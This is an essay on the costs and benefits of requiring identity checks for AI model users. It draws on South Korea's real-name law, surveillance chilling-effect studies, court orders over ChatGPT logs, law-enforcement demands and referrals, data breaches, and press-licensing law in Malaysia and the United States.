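AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. If the strongest hacking model is available only to vetted users, they can find and repair flaws before everyone else gets a similar tool. Suppose that such a model reveals 1,000 serious flaws, and that software makers fix 15% of the remaining ones each month. After three months 614 are left, and after six months 377. In this invented example, a delay of six months instead of three would leave 237 fewer flaws open when everyone else gets a similar tool. The developer creates the delay by keeping the weights private, but an attacker could avoid it by opening an ordinary account on the day of release, unless the developer checks users or adds a safeguard that refuses dangerous requests.

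Defenders have to use the delay to make repairs, and a repair helps only once users have installed it. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model worked backwards from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore shorten the delay for anybody who has not yet updated.

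So far, the harm from open models' hacking ability is hard to see in public evidence. Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 was as dangerous as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that caused alarm in April, and that little had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Epoch AI's hacking index rates GLM-5.3 slightly lower, at 160 against 165. Within weeks, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software had led people to speak of a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it. Many of the people reporting those flaws were trying to get them fixed, so the surge in reports doesn't show how many attacks took place.

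The case against a register starts with the number of people it has to check. Suppose a service has a million customers, 100 of whom intend harm. If the check blocks 50 of them and 30 of those move elsewhere, a million people have identified themselves to stop 20, which is 50,000 checks for each person stopped. If the same 100 were among 10,000 applicants for a specialised hacking model, it would take 500 checks to stop each person. The 20 who give up are probably the less determined ones, so a register would help more against biological weapons, where part of the danger is an amateur with a capable assistant, than against professional cybercrime.

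A government that finds users escaping the register may then try to ban the tools they use to do it. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that age checks tempt governments to ban VPNs, which many employees use to reach their companies' networks, or to stop people from installing open-source operating systems. For AI, the equivalent would be a ban on open weights. Washington debated one in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Such a ban would remove one way to use AI without sending data to its developer. Americans would also have had to stop using Kimi K3.1 Pro, while attackers abroad could have kept downloading it.

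## What identity checks do to lawful use

Identity checks also turn away people who mean no harm. In the earlier example of a service with a million customers, the check stopped 20 harmful users. If 1% of the other customers left because of it, the service would lose about 10,000 lawful users, or 500 for each harmful one. Among 10,000 applicants for a specialised hacking model, the same 1% loss would be about 100 people, or five for each harmful one.

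Nobody has published the percentage of lawful use that an AI service loses when it checks users' identities. The closest evidence comes from South Korea, which made people identify themselves before posting on large websites between 2007 and 2012. Researchers have also studied what people read and searched for after learning in 2013 how closely the US government monitored the internet. Both sets of findings suggest that some lawful activity disappears, but they differ on how much and for how long.

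### Fear, trouble and missing papers

People abandon identity checks for several reasons, and only fear produces a chilling effect. Some people may stop asking a chatbot about abortion because the question could be traced to them. Others can't be bothered to photograph a passport, or don't have one. A company can make the check quicker and accept more documents, but neither change will reassure someone who doesn't want their name stored beside their questions.

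A count of closed accounts can miss the chilling effect entirely, because a user may pass the identity check and keep asking for recipes but stop asking about sensitive subjects. The count can also overstate the loss, since some people who leave will ask the same questions elsewhere.

Exclusion is the easiest of these losses to estimate. In a British government survey from 2021, 2% of adults had no photographic identity document, and 9% had none that was both in date and a good likeness. A strict check could therefore exclude 20,000 to 90,000 people from a service with a million British users, if those users resembled the adults in the survey. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity.

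### South Korea's real-name law

According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, South Korean politicians who worried about the effect of online comments on voters first introduced an identity check in 2004, for election-related websites. Both main parties supported the wider law of 2007, which followed several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments, as Lee (2012) reports in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*.

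The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2012) reports that the law at first covered portals and sites for users' own videos and writing if they had at least 300,000 visitors a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

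Before someone could post, the site usually asked a credit-rating company to confirm the person's name and resident registration number, which the state gives to each citizen. If the site allowed nicknames, other users saw only the nickname. The site had to keep the identity details until six months after the post came down, which meant indefinitely if nobody deleted it. A site that defied an order to check its users faced a fine of up to 30 million won, then roughly $30,000.

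People could still read without identifying themselves. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, also exempted blogs and social networks, and Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* lists Facebook and Twitter among the services the rule did not cover.

Foreigners and Koreans living abroad who had no registration number could not pass the usual check. The court concluded that the law in effect denied them freedom of expression entirely. A promise to protect their data would not have helped them, because they were silent for lack of a number rather than out of fear.

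### Fewer insults and fewer casual posters

Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, collected political posts from two popular forums before and after the law took effect in July 2007. One forum allowed nicknames, and the other already displayed real names. They used the same weeks of 2006 as a comparison. The table shows their results for the nickname forum.

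| Measure | 2007, before the law | 2007, after the law | 2006, earlier weeks | 2006, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts containing swear words (60 days) | 5.2% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Posts per day (three weeks) | 462 | 388 | 976 | 1,006 |
| People posting per day (three weeks) | 122 | 117 | 145 | 165 |

Swearing on the nickname forum fell by more than a quarter, whereas it had risen slightly in the same period of 2006. On the real-name forum, the law made little difference to swearing or slander. This suggests that the loss of anonymity, rather than a national change of mood, made people on the nickname forum more careful.

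Cho and Kim also counted posts containing any of 52 "slanderous" expressions, including vulgar nicknames for the president and other politicians. The number of these posts fell as well, but not all of that is a gain. When people give up a rude but lawful nickname for the president because the police could identify them, that is a chilling effect, but it counts as a success under Cho and Kim's measure.

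The researchers found 16% fewer posts a day in the short term, but concluded that the law had little to do with participation overall, because the number of posts recovered and then grew over six months. However, those six months included the campaign for the December 2007 presidential election, which would have brought people to a political forum anyway. Of the members who had posted on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the following month, compared with 37% in 2006. People who had posted only once were the most likely to stay away, while frequent posters became more active.

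Inconvenience probably explains little of this drop. Most large Korean sites had already checked members' registration numbers at sign-up, so existing members had nothing new to do, but the well-publicised law reminded them that the police could find them. The comparison still rests on one earlier year, and people may have found the politics of summer 2006 more interesting.

*인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) is an empirical study of the same law that examined the boards of a community website. After the law, members wrote fewer posts and replies and deleted more of what they had written, and the posts came from fewer internet addresses. Abuse declined in replies, mainly where people had been trading insults, but not in original posts.

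Woo and colleagues found fewer heavy users after the law, whereas Cho and Kim found that heavy users were more active. The two teams studied different websites and defined a heavy user differently. Cho and Kim point out that the earlier study covered only ten days on either side of the change, which is too short to show whether people came back.

The regulator's own study was less encouraging than either. It put the fall in malicious comments at only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012).

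### The theft and the ruling

In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the South Korean portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. Index on Censorship's *South Korea* reports that the government then planned to scrap the real-name system. Cooper, in *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users*, argues that the real-name law made the theft worse because the stolen data reportedly included resident registration numbers. Koreans could not normally change these numbers at the time. The companies had encrypted some of the more sensitive information.

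Many websites had asked for such numbers before 2007, so the law was not the only reason they held them. But it prevented large sites from stopping, and after the theft even people who trusted the police had a reason not to identify themselves.

In 2010, the online newspaper Media Today and three people who had tried to comment anonymously had already challenged the law. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck it down on 23 August 2012. The judges accepted that the law had a legitimate aim and that people may take more care if they know the authorities can identify them. They also rejected the claim that the check was censorship, because nobody examined or removed posts. But they held that the state had less intrusive ways to deal with abuse. Police could usually trace a poster through technical records, and a person using a stolen name would defeat the real-name check too. Victims could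 ask a site to block a post or could sue its writer.

The court also doubted that the law worked. It noted that research submitted by the regulator showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts, while Korean users were moving to foreign sites and exempt social networks. It weighed this doubtful benefit against the law's harms, finding that it silenced lawful users, excluded people without registration numbers and created a risk of leaks. In its view, the law treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers.

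The judges inferred the chilling effect rather than measuring it. They reasoned that people who must give their name and number, and who are unsure what the law forbids, will probably decide not to post. The court held that the state must clearly show a public benefit before it restricts speech in advance, so the lack of good evidence counted against the law. A defender of the law could object that the judges were speculating, and a court that required users to prove their loss might have decided differently.

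In 2021, South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a rule requiring news sites to check users' identities during election campaigns. The next year, however, it voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### Reading and searching after June 2013

Asking a chatbot a question is more like looking something up than posting in public. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme for collecting data from large internet companies. Many readers now had reason to think that the government could see what they read, even though they did not have to prove their identity.

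Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and car bombs. The articles matched terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and they had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines in June 2013.

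Monthly views of the 48 articles dropped by about 995,000, or more than 30%. The article on Hamas distorted the trends, because readers rushed to it during the Gaza wars of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the drop was about 694,000 views, or 24%, and the trend changed from a rise of 41,000 views a month to a fall of 26,000. Leaving it out is reasonable given the wars, but the evidence for a lasting decline depends on that choice.

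Total English Wikipedia traffic also fell by about 15% that June. Subtracting this leaves a drop of around 10% that could be due to fear of surveillance. Penney then compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles on security agencies and infrastructure, and found no comparable drop in the comparison groups after correcting for how each month's views depend on the last.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises his care but notes that the article view counts covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That could produce a false decline, although it should have affected the comparison articles too. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 is harder to rule out as a cause, because it probably increased interest in bombs and terrorism just before the revelations. Some of the fall in June may be that interest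 fading, and articles about bridges or government agencies would not show the same decline.

It is also uncertain whether the effect lasted. Readers seem to have returned to these articles by 2019, though gaps in the older data make the comparison rough.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries, which independent raters scored for sensitivity. According to an early draft quoted by Vice, searches for terms likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2 percentage points, while Penney cites 5% from a later version. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, accepted that the United States had seen a small, definite change, but called it "a wild exaggeration" to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

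An earlier change at Google was closer to an identity check. In March 2012 the company began to combine the data it held on each user across its services, which made searching less anonymous. Searches on sensitive subjects fell by 3% to 7% compared with ordinary ones, and health searches fell most, but the effect lasted only a month or two.

### Weibo's deadline

China ordered its microblogging services to verify users' names by 16 March 2012. King-wa Fu, Chung-hong Chan and Michael Chau, researchers in Hong Kong, were already collecting posts from several hundred thousand widely followed accounts on Sina Weibo, the largest of these services. They reported in 2013 that the rule might have stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects.

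The researchers were right to be cautious, because users had several reasons to avoid politics that spring. The Communist Party dismissed Bo Xilai, one of its most prominent politicians, the day before the deadline, and Weibo suspended all comments for three days at the end of the month because of rumours. Censors may also have deleted some posts before the researchers could collect them. Sina told investors in April that it had not managed to verify all its users, so, as in South Korea, any effect came partly from the announcement of the rule rather than from the check itself.

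### Questions to a chatbot

There is very little direct evidence about chatbots. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot with or without an identity check and then compared what they asked about health, law, sex or politics. Outsiders can study Wikipedia's readers because it publishes the number of views for each article, but AI companies publish no such figures. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it might give the police users' conversations about plans to hurt others. Only OpenAI could compare what users asked before and after the announcement.

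A 2014 experiment suggests why anonymity might matter. Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had 239 people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosure and showed sadness more openly. If people confide in chatbots because they think no human is listening, then asking them for a passport or warning them that staff may read their messages could make them less frank, though the experiment tested neither measure.

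Requiring a passport might also change little, because most users have already given an email address, and many a phone number or card details. A careful person may therefore already avoid certain questions. South Koreans who had registered years earlier still changed their behaviour when the law reminded them that they had, but the Google searches suggest that people can get used to such a change quickly.

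What triggers the check probably matters too. If a company checks everyone at sign-up, no particular question looks risky. Anthropic mainly checks accounts it has flagged, and its policy refers to "certain circumstances" without listing them. A nurse who wants to know about lethal doses, or a student reading about nerve agents, may guess that asking could lead to a demand for identification, and so not ask. The South Korean court described the same problem among users who did not know exactly what the law prohibited.

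### Introducing a check in stages

A company could measure these effects by introducing the check to a random group of customers first. To separate fear from inconvenience, it would also need a group that does an equally tedious task without giving a name. The figures below are invented.

| What users have to do | Lawful questions on sensitive subjects, per 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 400 |
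| A task as long as the check, with no name | 380 |
| An identity check | 340 |
| An identity check, with a reminder that the company may report conversations | 310 |

Inconvenience accounts for 20 lost questions, the identity requirement for 40 and the reminder for 30. Some of the 40 would be lost because people lack an accepted document. If the company had asked everyone beforehand which documents they held, it could repeat the comparison among those who could have passed the check. It would also have to count people who abandoned the check as having asked no questions, because excluding them would leave out the users most affected.

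The experiment would not have to be large. If 30% of users normally ask at least one such question in a month, about 14,400 people in each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 28.5%. That is a relative fall of 5%, similar to the larger estimate for Google searches. The experiment should run for at least six months, since the effect might fade.

News coverage could spoil the comparison, because customers who have not yet faced the check may read about it and become cautious too. The company should therefore start counting before it announces anything.

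Regulators could compare whole services instead. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two Chinese investment forums that introduced real-name checks at different times. Information quality improved on the forum that adopted the checks first, relative to the other, so a fair test should record benefits as well as losses. South Korea could have made a similar comparison in 2009 between sites just above and just below its new threshold of 100,000 daily visitors.

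The most useful outcomes to count are lawful questions by subject, people who abandon the identity check, people who fail it because they lack a document, and harmful requests. Interviews or browsing records from volunteers could show how many of those who left found an answer elsewhere. Counting questions by subject requires the company to analyse private conversations, which could itself frighten users. The company could reduce this problem by using software to sort the questions, keeping only the totals for each group, and deleting the link to individual accounts.

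## How states and thieves use the records

A company that stores users' names with their questions cannot guarantee who will read them later. A court can order it to keep records it meant to delete, police can demand a copy, a new government can change the law, and a thief can break in. None of them has to ask users to identify themselves again. Similarly, Romania's police reportedly planned to confiscate typewriters using the 1950 register, which owners had already filled in.

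### What each record holds

| Record | What it contains | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Register of presses | An owner's name and address | Who had the means to print |
| Type sample | A typed page and the owner's details | Whether a page that police have found matches the machine |
| AI account | Contact or payment details, requests, answers and uploaded files | What a person asked, even if nobody else ever saw it |

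The first two records are of little use until an investigator has a suspicious page. An investigation can start with an AI account, because police can pick a person and read what they asked, or pick a sentence and ask the company who typed it. Someone who asks ten questions a day leaves a record of about 7,300 in two years, unless they delete them. Pfefferkorn (2026), a legal scholar at Stanford, points out that a model is more useful the more information it retains about its user, so the company has a commercial reason to keep a fuller log, which also helps the police.

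### An order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally erases a deleted ChatGPT conversation within 30 days. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered it to stop. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and they suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get round paywalls were especially likely to delete their conversations. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court thought it too early to decide whether saving everything was proportionate, and required OpenAI to do so in the meantime.

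The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, the Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most businesses using the programming interface. According to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans and businesses whose contracts already prevented OpenAI from storing their requests. Large customers had thus bought a protection that ordinary users did not have. The users were not parties to the lawsuit, and the judge denied one user's request to be heard.

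The two sides later agreed to end the duty from 26 September 2025, and the court approved this on 9 October. But the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Lightcap wrote in October that the company still held some data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open.

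The publishers also wanted to read users' conversations. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected to handing over 20 million of them, although it had earlier proposed a sample of that size. The court ordered OpenAI to produce them with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from 2022 to 2024, so OpenAI would have held these conversations even without a preservation order.

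Removing names from the records may not be enough to hide who the users are. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by 650,000 customers, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at The New York Times identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. A court order restricts what the publishers' lawyers may do with the chats, and no such order restricted the people who read the AOL data, but people tell a chatbot far more than they type into a search box.

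### Warrants and subpoenas

In October 2025 a court in Maine unsealed a search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Federal agents were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT. They asked OpenAI who had typed the prompts he mentioned. Brewster (2025) reported in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* that investigators had struggled until then to identify the suspect. They seem to have identified him mostly from other things he told the agent, so the case shows what data police can request more clearly than it shows how useful that data is.

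Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, stressed that warrants similar to the known one might still be under seal. OpenAI's figures support this. In the second half of 2024, the company received 13 legal demands for content, a category that includes search warrants, and disclosed data in ten cases.

The table combines half-yearly reports from OpenAI and Anthropic with the newest figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

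| Company and period | Account details | Chats and files | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Demands on OpenAI grew about elevenfold in eighteen months, much faster than its number of users. The 794 requests of early 2026 still come to less than one per million of ChatGPT's around one billion weekly users, though a request can cover several accounts. The counts leave out national security demands, which American companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249.

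The companies refuse some requests or find nothing to disclose. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content, 146 of 224 requests for account details, and one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests and seven of the other twenty.

American police generally need a judge's warrant to read stored messages, but they can often get a name, an email address and payment information with a subpoena, which may not need a judge's approval. An identity check makes the subpoena more useful, because somebody has compared the name with a passport.

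The US Department of Homeland Security can issue some kinds of subpoena itself, and EFF reports that it has used them to demand the identities of people who had criticised the government, attended protests or documented immigration raids. When several users went to court, the department withdrew the demands before a judge could rule. According to EFF's list, Reddit counted 21 such subpoenas from the department in the second half of 2025. EFF campaigns against these subpoenas, and some of those it lists may have been routine. A user can challenge a demand only after hearing of it, so a company's promise to notify its users may protect them more than the legal standard does.

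### Tumbler Ridge

Governments have also pressed AI companies to report users without waiting for a demand. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager, for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) was among the first reports of the ban.

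OpenAI's rule, as quoted by the Canadian site Seek Your Sounds, was to alert the police only to "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It had seen no such risk in June. The day after the shooting, the company had a previously arranged meeting with British Columbia's government and did not mention the account. A day later it asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

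O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had since loosened its criteria for an imminent threat and would have reported the account under the new ones. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI found it only when the police published her name.

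The second account is a good argument for identity checks, because OpenAI could have recognised her when she came back if it had verified both accounts. A check would not have changed the decision in June, though, because OpenAI already had an account it could have reported and chose not to report it.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide which ones the RCMP should see. Solomon said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed, but a spokesperson did not confirm this in BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Such a review could expose people to a police visit for messages that the company had already examined and decided not to report. OpenAI could carry it out without collecting new data, by applying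 a new rule to the messages it already had.

Altman later apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported.

On 10 June Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a regulator for social media and AI chatbots. Companies would have to disclose how they decide when to notify the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026), but the bill would not require them to make a report. British Columbia had asked for a duty to report, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticized its omission in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Families are suing OpenAI, and it is uncertain whether the company had any legal duty to warn.

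### Reporting people before a crime

The case for reporting is that OpenAI's staff had already read the messages, and withholding them protected Van Rootselaar's privacy from the police, who were best placed to assess the danger. Police may have information that a company lacks. Officers had visited her home several times over her mental health and had once removed guns, which they later returned. Sean Fraser, the federal justice minister, told paNOW that he wanted to know which conversations the police were "blind to". But the earlier visits also weaken the case, because the police already had serious warnings about her and might not have acted differently after one more.

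The main difficulty is that such attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a billion users are planning one, and that the company reports 90 of them. If it also wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the others, the police receive about 10,000 mistaken reports, and fewer than 1% of reports concern a real plan. These rates are invented, but an error rate of one in 100,000 would be extraordinarily good for judging what somebody means. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable". She thought Canada could still write a narrow duty to report serious threats.

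OpenAI gave as one reason for caution that a mistaken report can frighten the person the police visit. A company that is punished for failing to report a killer, but not for mistakenly reporting a novelist, will also tend to report too much. People with violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

OpenAI reported users to the authorities more than 200 times between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not give an earlier figure or say how many reports led to charges. In those three months it volunteered more cases than the 146 in which governments had demanded content over the previous six months. American law requires the company to report child sexual abuse material, and it filed far more of these reports, 126,597 in the first half of 2026.

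In one referral, OpenAI sent the FBI messages in which a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil wrote about killing his eight-year-old son, and the FBI alerted Brazil (BBC News Mundo, *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera*, 2026). State police arrested him on 19 June, three days after receiving the information and a day before they believed he meant to act. The BBC reports that they found a rope tied in a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances. He spent 54 days in custody and had not been charged when the BBC reported the case in September. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot, and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could help either side, because they would show whether the chatbot had encouraged him or he had ignored its advice to get help.

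Rijo reports that OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Outsiders would need to know how many referrals led the police to a real threat, and how many led them to somebody harmless, to judge whether the referrals do more good than harm.

### Stolen passports

In September 2025, hackers broke into a customer service system that the chat platform Discord used. Discord said the following month that they might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users. The hackers claimed to have many more. Discord called this an attempt to extort money and refused to pay. It named the supplier as 5CA, a Dutch support company, which denied that anyone had hacked its own systems or that it had handled identity documents for Discord.

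The images came largely from people appealing against a decision about their age. Discord's ordinary check was designed to keep no documents, but users it misjudged could send a passport to the support staff, and those copies stayed in the support system. A company that offers generous appeals may therefore accumulate the documents that its main check was meant to avoid keeping. OpenAI sends applicants back to Persona instead of letting its support staff handle their documents, which has the advantage of keeping copies out of its support system.

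Tea, an American app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, had a similar breach in July 2025. Intruders took about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs that women had submitted to verify their accounts, and strangers soon shared them online. Tea had told users that it would delete the pictures after the check, but said it had kept older ones to comply with police requirements on preventing cyberbullying.

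Victims of such thefts can change their passwords but not their faces or dates of birth. In South Korea in 2011, they could not change their registration numbers either.

In February 2026 security researchers published claims about Persona, the company that checks identities for both OpenAI and Anthropic. They had found nearly 2,500 files of readable code on a server intended for US government customers. They concluded from these files that Persona's software could run 269 kinds of check, including comparing a face with photographs of politicians, and could file reports of suspicious activity with the US Treasury. They also found a web address, active since November 2023, whose name combined "openai" with "watchlistdb", and inferred that OpenAI had been screening users against a watchlist well before it announced its identity checks in 2025.

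Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files were code for a web page and contained no personal data, and that nobody had broken in. The company also denied working for the US immigration authorities. On the published evidence, this was not a data breach. The code shows what Persona's product can do, and the company's customers include banks, which must file such reports by law. The code does not show which functions OpenAI had switched on. Users cannot find out either, so they have to rely on the two companies' descriptions.

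Thieves can do harm with chat logs alone. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' conversations. In November that year, intruders at Mixpanel, an analytics company, took names and email addresses from businesses' OpenAI accounts but no chats. Neither exposure combined conversations with passports. When separate companies hold the two, as when Anthropic leaves identity images with Persona, a thief must break into both companies to connect them, but a court can order each one to hand over its records.

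### Newspaper permits in Malaysia

The power to withdraw a licence, like a file, can outlast its purpose. Malaysia's Printing Presses and Publications Act 1984 requires a licence to operate a press and a permit to publish a newspaper. It replaced a British colonial law introduced in 1948, at the start of a communist insurgency. After race riots in 1969, the government defended these controls as a way to stop newspapers from inflaming tension between Malays, Chinese and Indians. The danger was real, since the riots had killed nearly 200 people by the official count.

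Under the 1984 Act, publishers had to renew their permits every year, and the home minister had "absolute discretion" to refuse. In October 1987, during a dispute over Chinese-language schools, the police detained more than 100 people, including opposition politicians and activists. The government withdrew the permits of three newspapers, *The Star*, *Sin Chew Jit Poh* and *Watan*, saying it was preventing racial violence. The papers could not publish again until the following March. Parliament then amended the Act to stop courts from reviewing the minister's decisions.

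Parliament removed that bar in 2012, along with the annual renewal and the words "absolute discretion". It also required the minister to hear a publisher before revoking a permit. Publishers still needed a permit, and the minister could still suspend it.

In July 2015 Malaysia's home ministry suspended two newspapers, *The Edge Weekly* and *The Edge Financial Daily*, for three months. It said their reporting on missing money at 1MDB, a state investment fund, could harm public order and the national interest. Prime Minister Najib Razak chaired the fund's advisory board. The publisher challenged the suspension in the High Court, which cancelled it on 21 September. The 2012 reform had made that possible, but the papers had already lost eight weeks in the middle of the scandal. In 2020 a court in Malaysia convicted Najib over money from a former 1MDB subsidiary.

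News websites needed no permit under the Act. Malaysiakini, an independent site, had been publishing online for a decade when the ministry refused it a permit to print a newspaper in 2010. The High Court overturned the refusal in 2012, holding that a permit was a right rather than a privilege. The Court of Appeal agreed a year later, but the ministry refused the permit again.

The Act also lets the minister ban individual publications, a term it defines broadly. In May 2023 officials used it to seize 172 rainbow-coloured Swatch watches, whose design they associated with gay rights. In November 2024 the High Court ordered them to return the watches, because the officials had no warrant and the ministry had banned the watches only after the seizure.

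## When a state may require a licence to use a means of expression

An American court would probably have struck down the Malaysian minister's "absolute discretion" over newspaper permits even if he had never refused one. American judges accept some licences for activities connected with speech, depending on what standard the official must apply, how soon the official must decide, whether a court can overturn the decision and whether applicants must give their names. European and United Nations rules raise similar questions but give governments more latitude. No supreme court appears to have ruled on a licence to use an AI model, so lawyers must argue from cases about pamphlets, films, newspaper boxes and computer code.

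### Pamphlets, newspaper boxes and films

Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious tracts in Griffin, Georgia, where nobody could distribute literature without written permission from the city manager. A local court fined her $50, with fifty days in jail if she did not pay. The city argued that it wanted to keep paper off its streets, and that she should have applied for permission before challenging the rule. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the US Supreme Court held that the rule was void on its face, so she had not needed to apply. The Court traced the First Amendment's freedom of the press to the struggle against licensing in England, where the system lapsed in 1695.

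Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide which publishers could put coin-operated newspaper boxes on city property. Publishers had to apply every year, and he could add any conditions he thought "necessary and reasonable". In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that he had too much discretion. A paper that depended on street sales might endorse him at the next election to keep its boxes. If he refused a critic, judges would have no standard for testing his reasons. The Court said the city had to set neutral criteria.

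The majority rejected the three dissenters' argument that a city entitled to ban the boxes altogether could also license them. It cited two cases about vans with loudspeakers. In the first, the Court stopped a police chief from choosing which vans could operate. Seven months later, it let another city ban them all. An official with discretion can silence only his critics, whereas a complete ban silences his friends too. By the same reasoning, a government might be free to ban a dangerous function of an AI model for everyone, but not to let an official choose who gets it.

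Delay can also work as censorship. A cinema owner in Baltimore showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have licensed it, but prosecuted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and set three conditions for this kind of censorship:

- The censor must go to court and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
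- Until a judge rules, the censor can hold up the film only for a short, fixed time.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland met none of them. In the only reported case that gave dates, a distributor had waited four months for a first ruling and six to win on appeal. The state's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case. This suggests that the board refused too often, although distributors may have sued only when they expected to win.

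The Court later limited these conditions to licensing schemes in which officials judge content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without going to court over each refusal, because its staff did not consider what anyone would say. The city still needed clear standards for granting permits, and applicants had to be able to challenge a refusal in court.

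### Speaking without giving a name

Los Angeles required handbills to carry the names and addresses of the people responsible for them, much as Britain required an imprint. Talley distributed handbills calling for a boycott of shops whose suppliers discriminated against black, Mexican and Asian workers, and a court fined him $10 for leaving out the names. The city said that names helped it to catch fraudsters and libellers, but its rule covered honest handbills too. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Talley v. California* (1960), reasoning that fear of reprisals might deter peaceful discussion. Justice Tom Clark, dissenting with two colleagues, wrote that the Constitution does not mention anonymous speech, that Talley had not shown that anyone would harm him, and that 36 states banned anonymous election literature.

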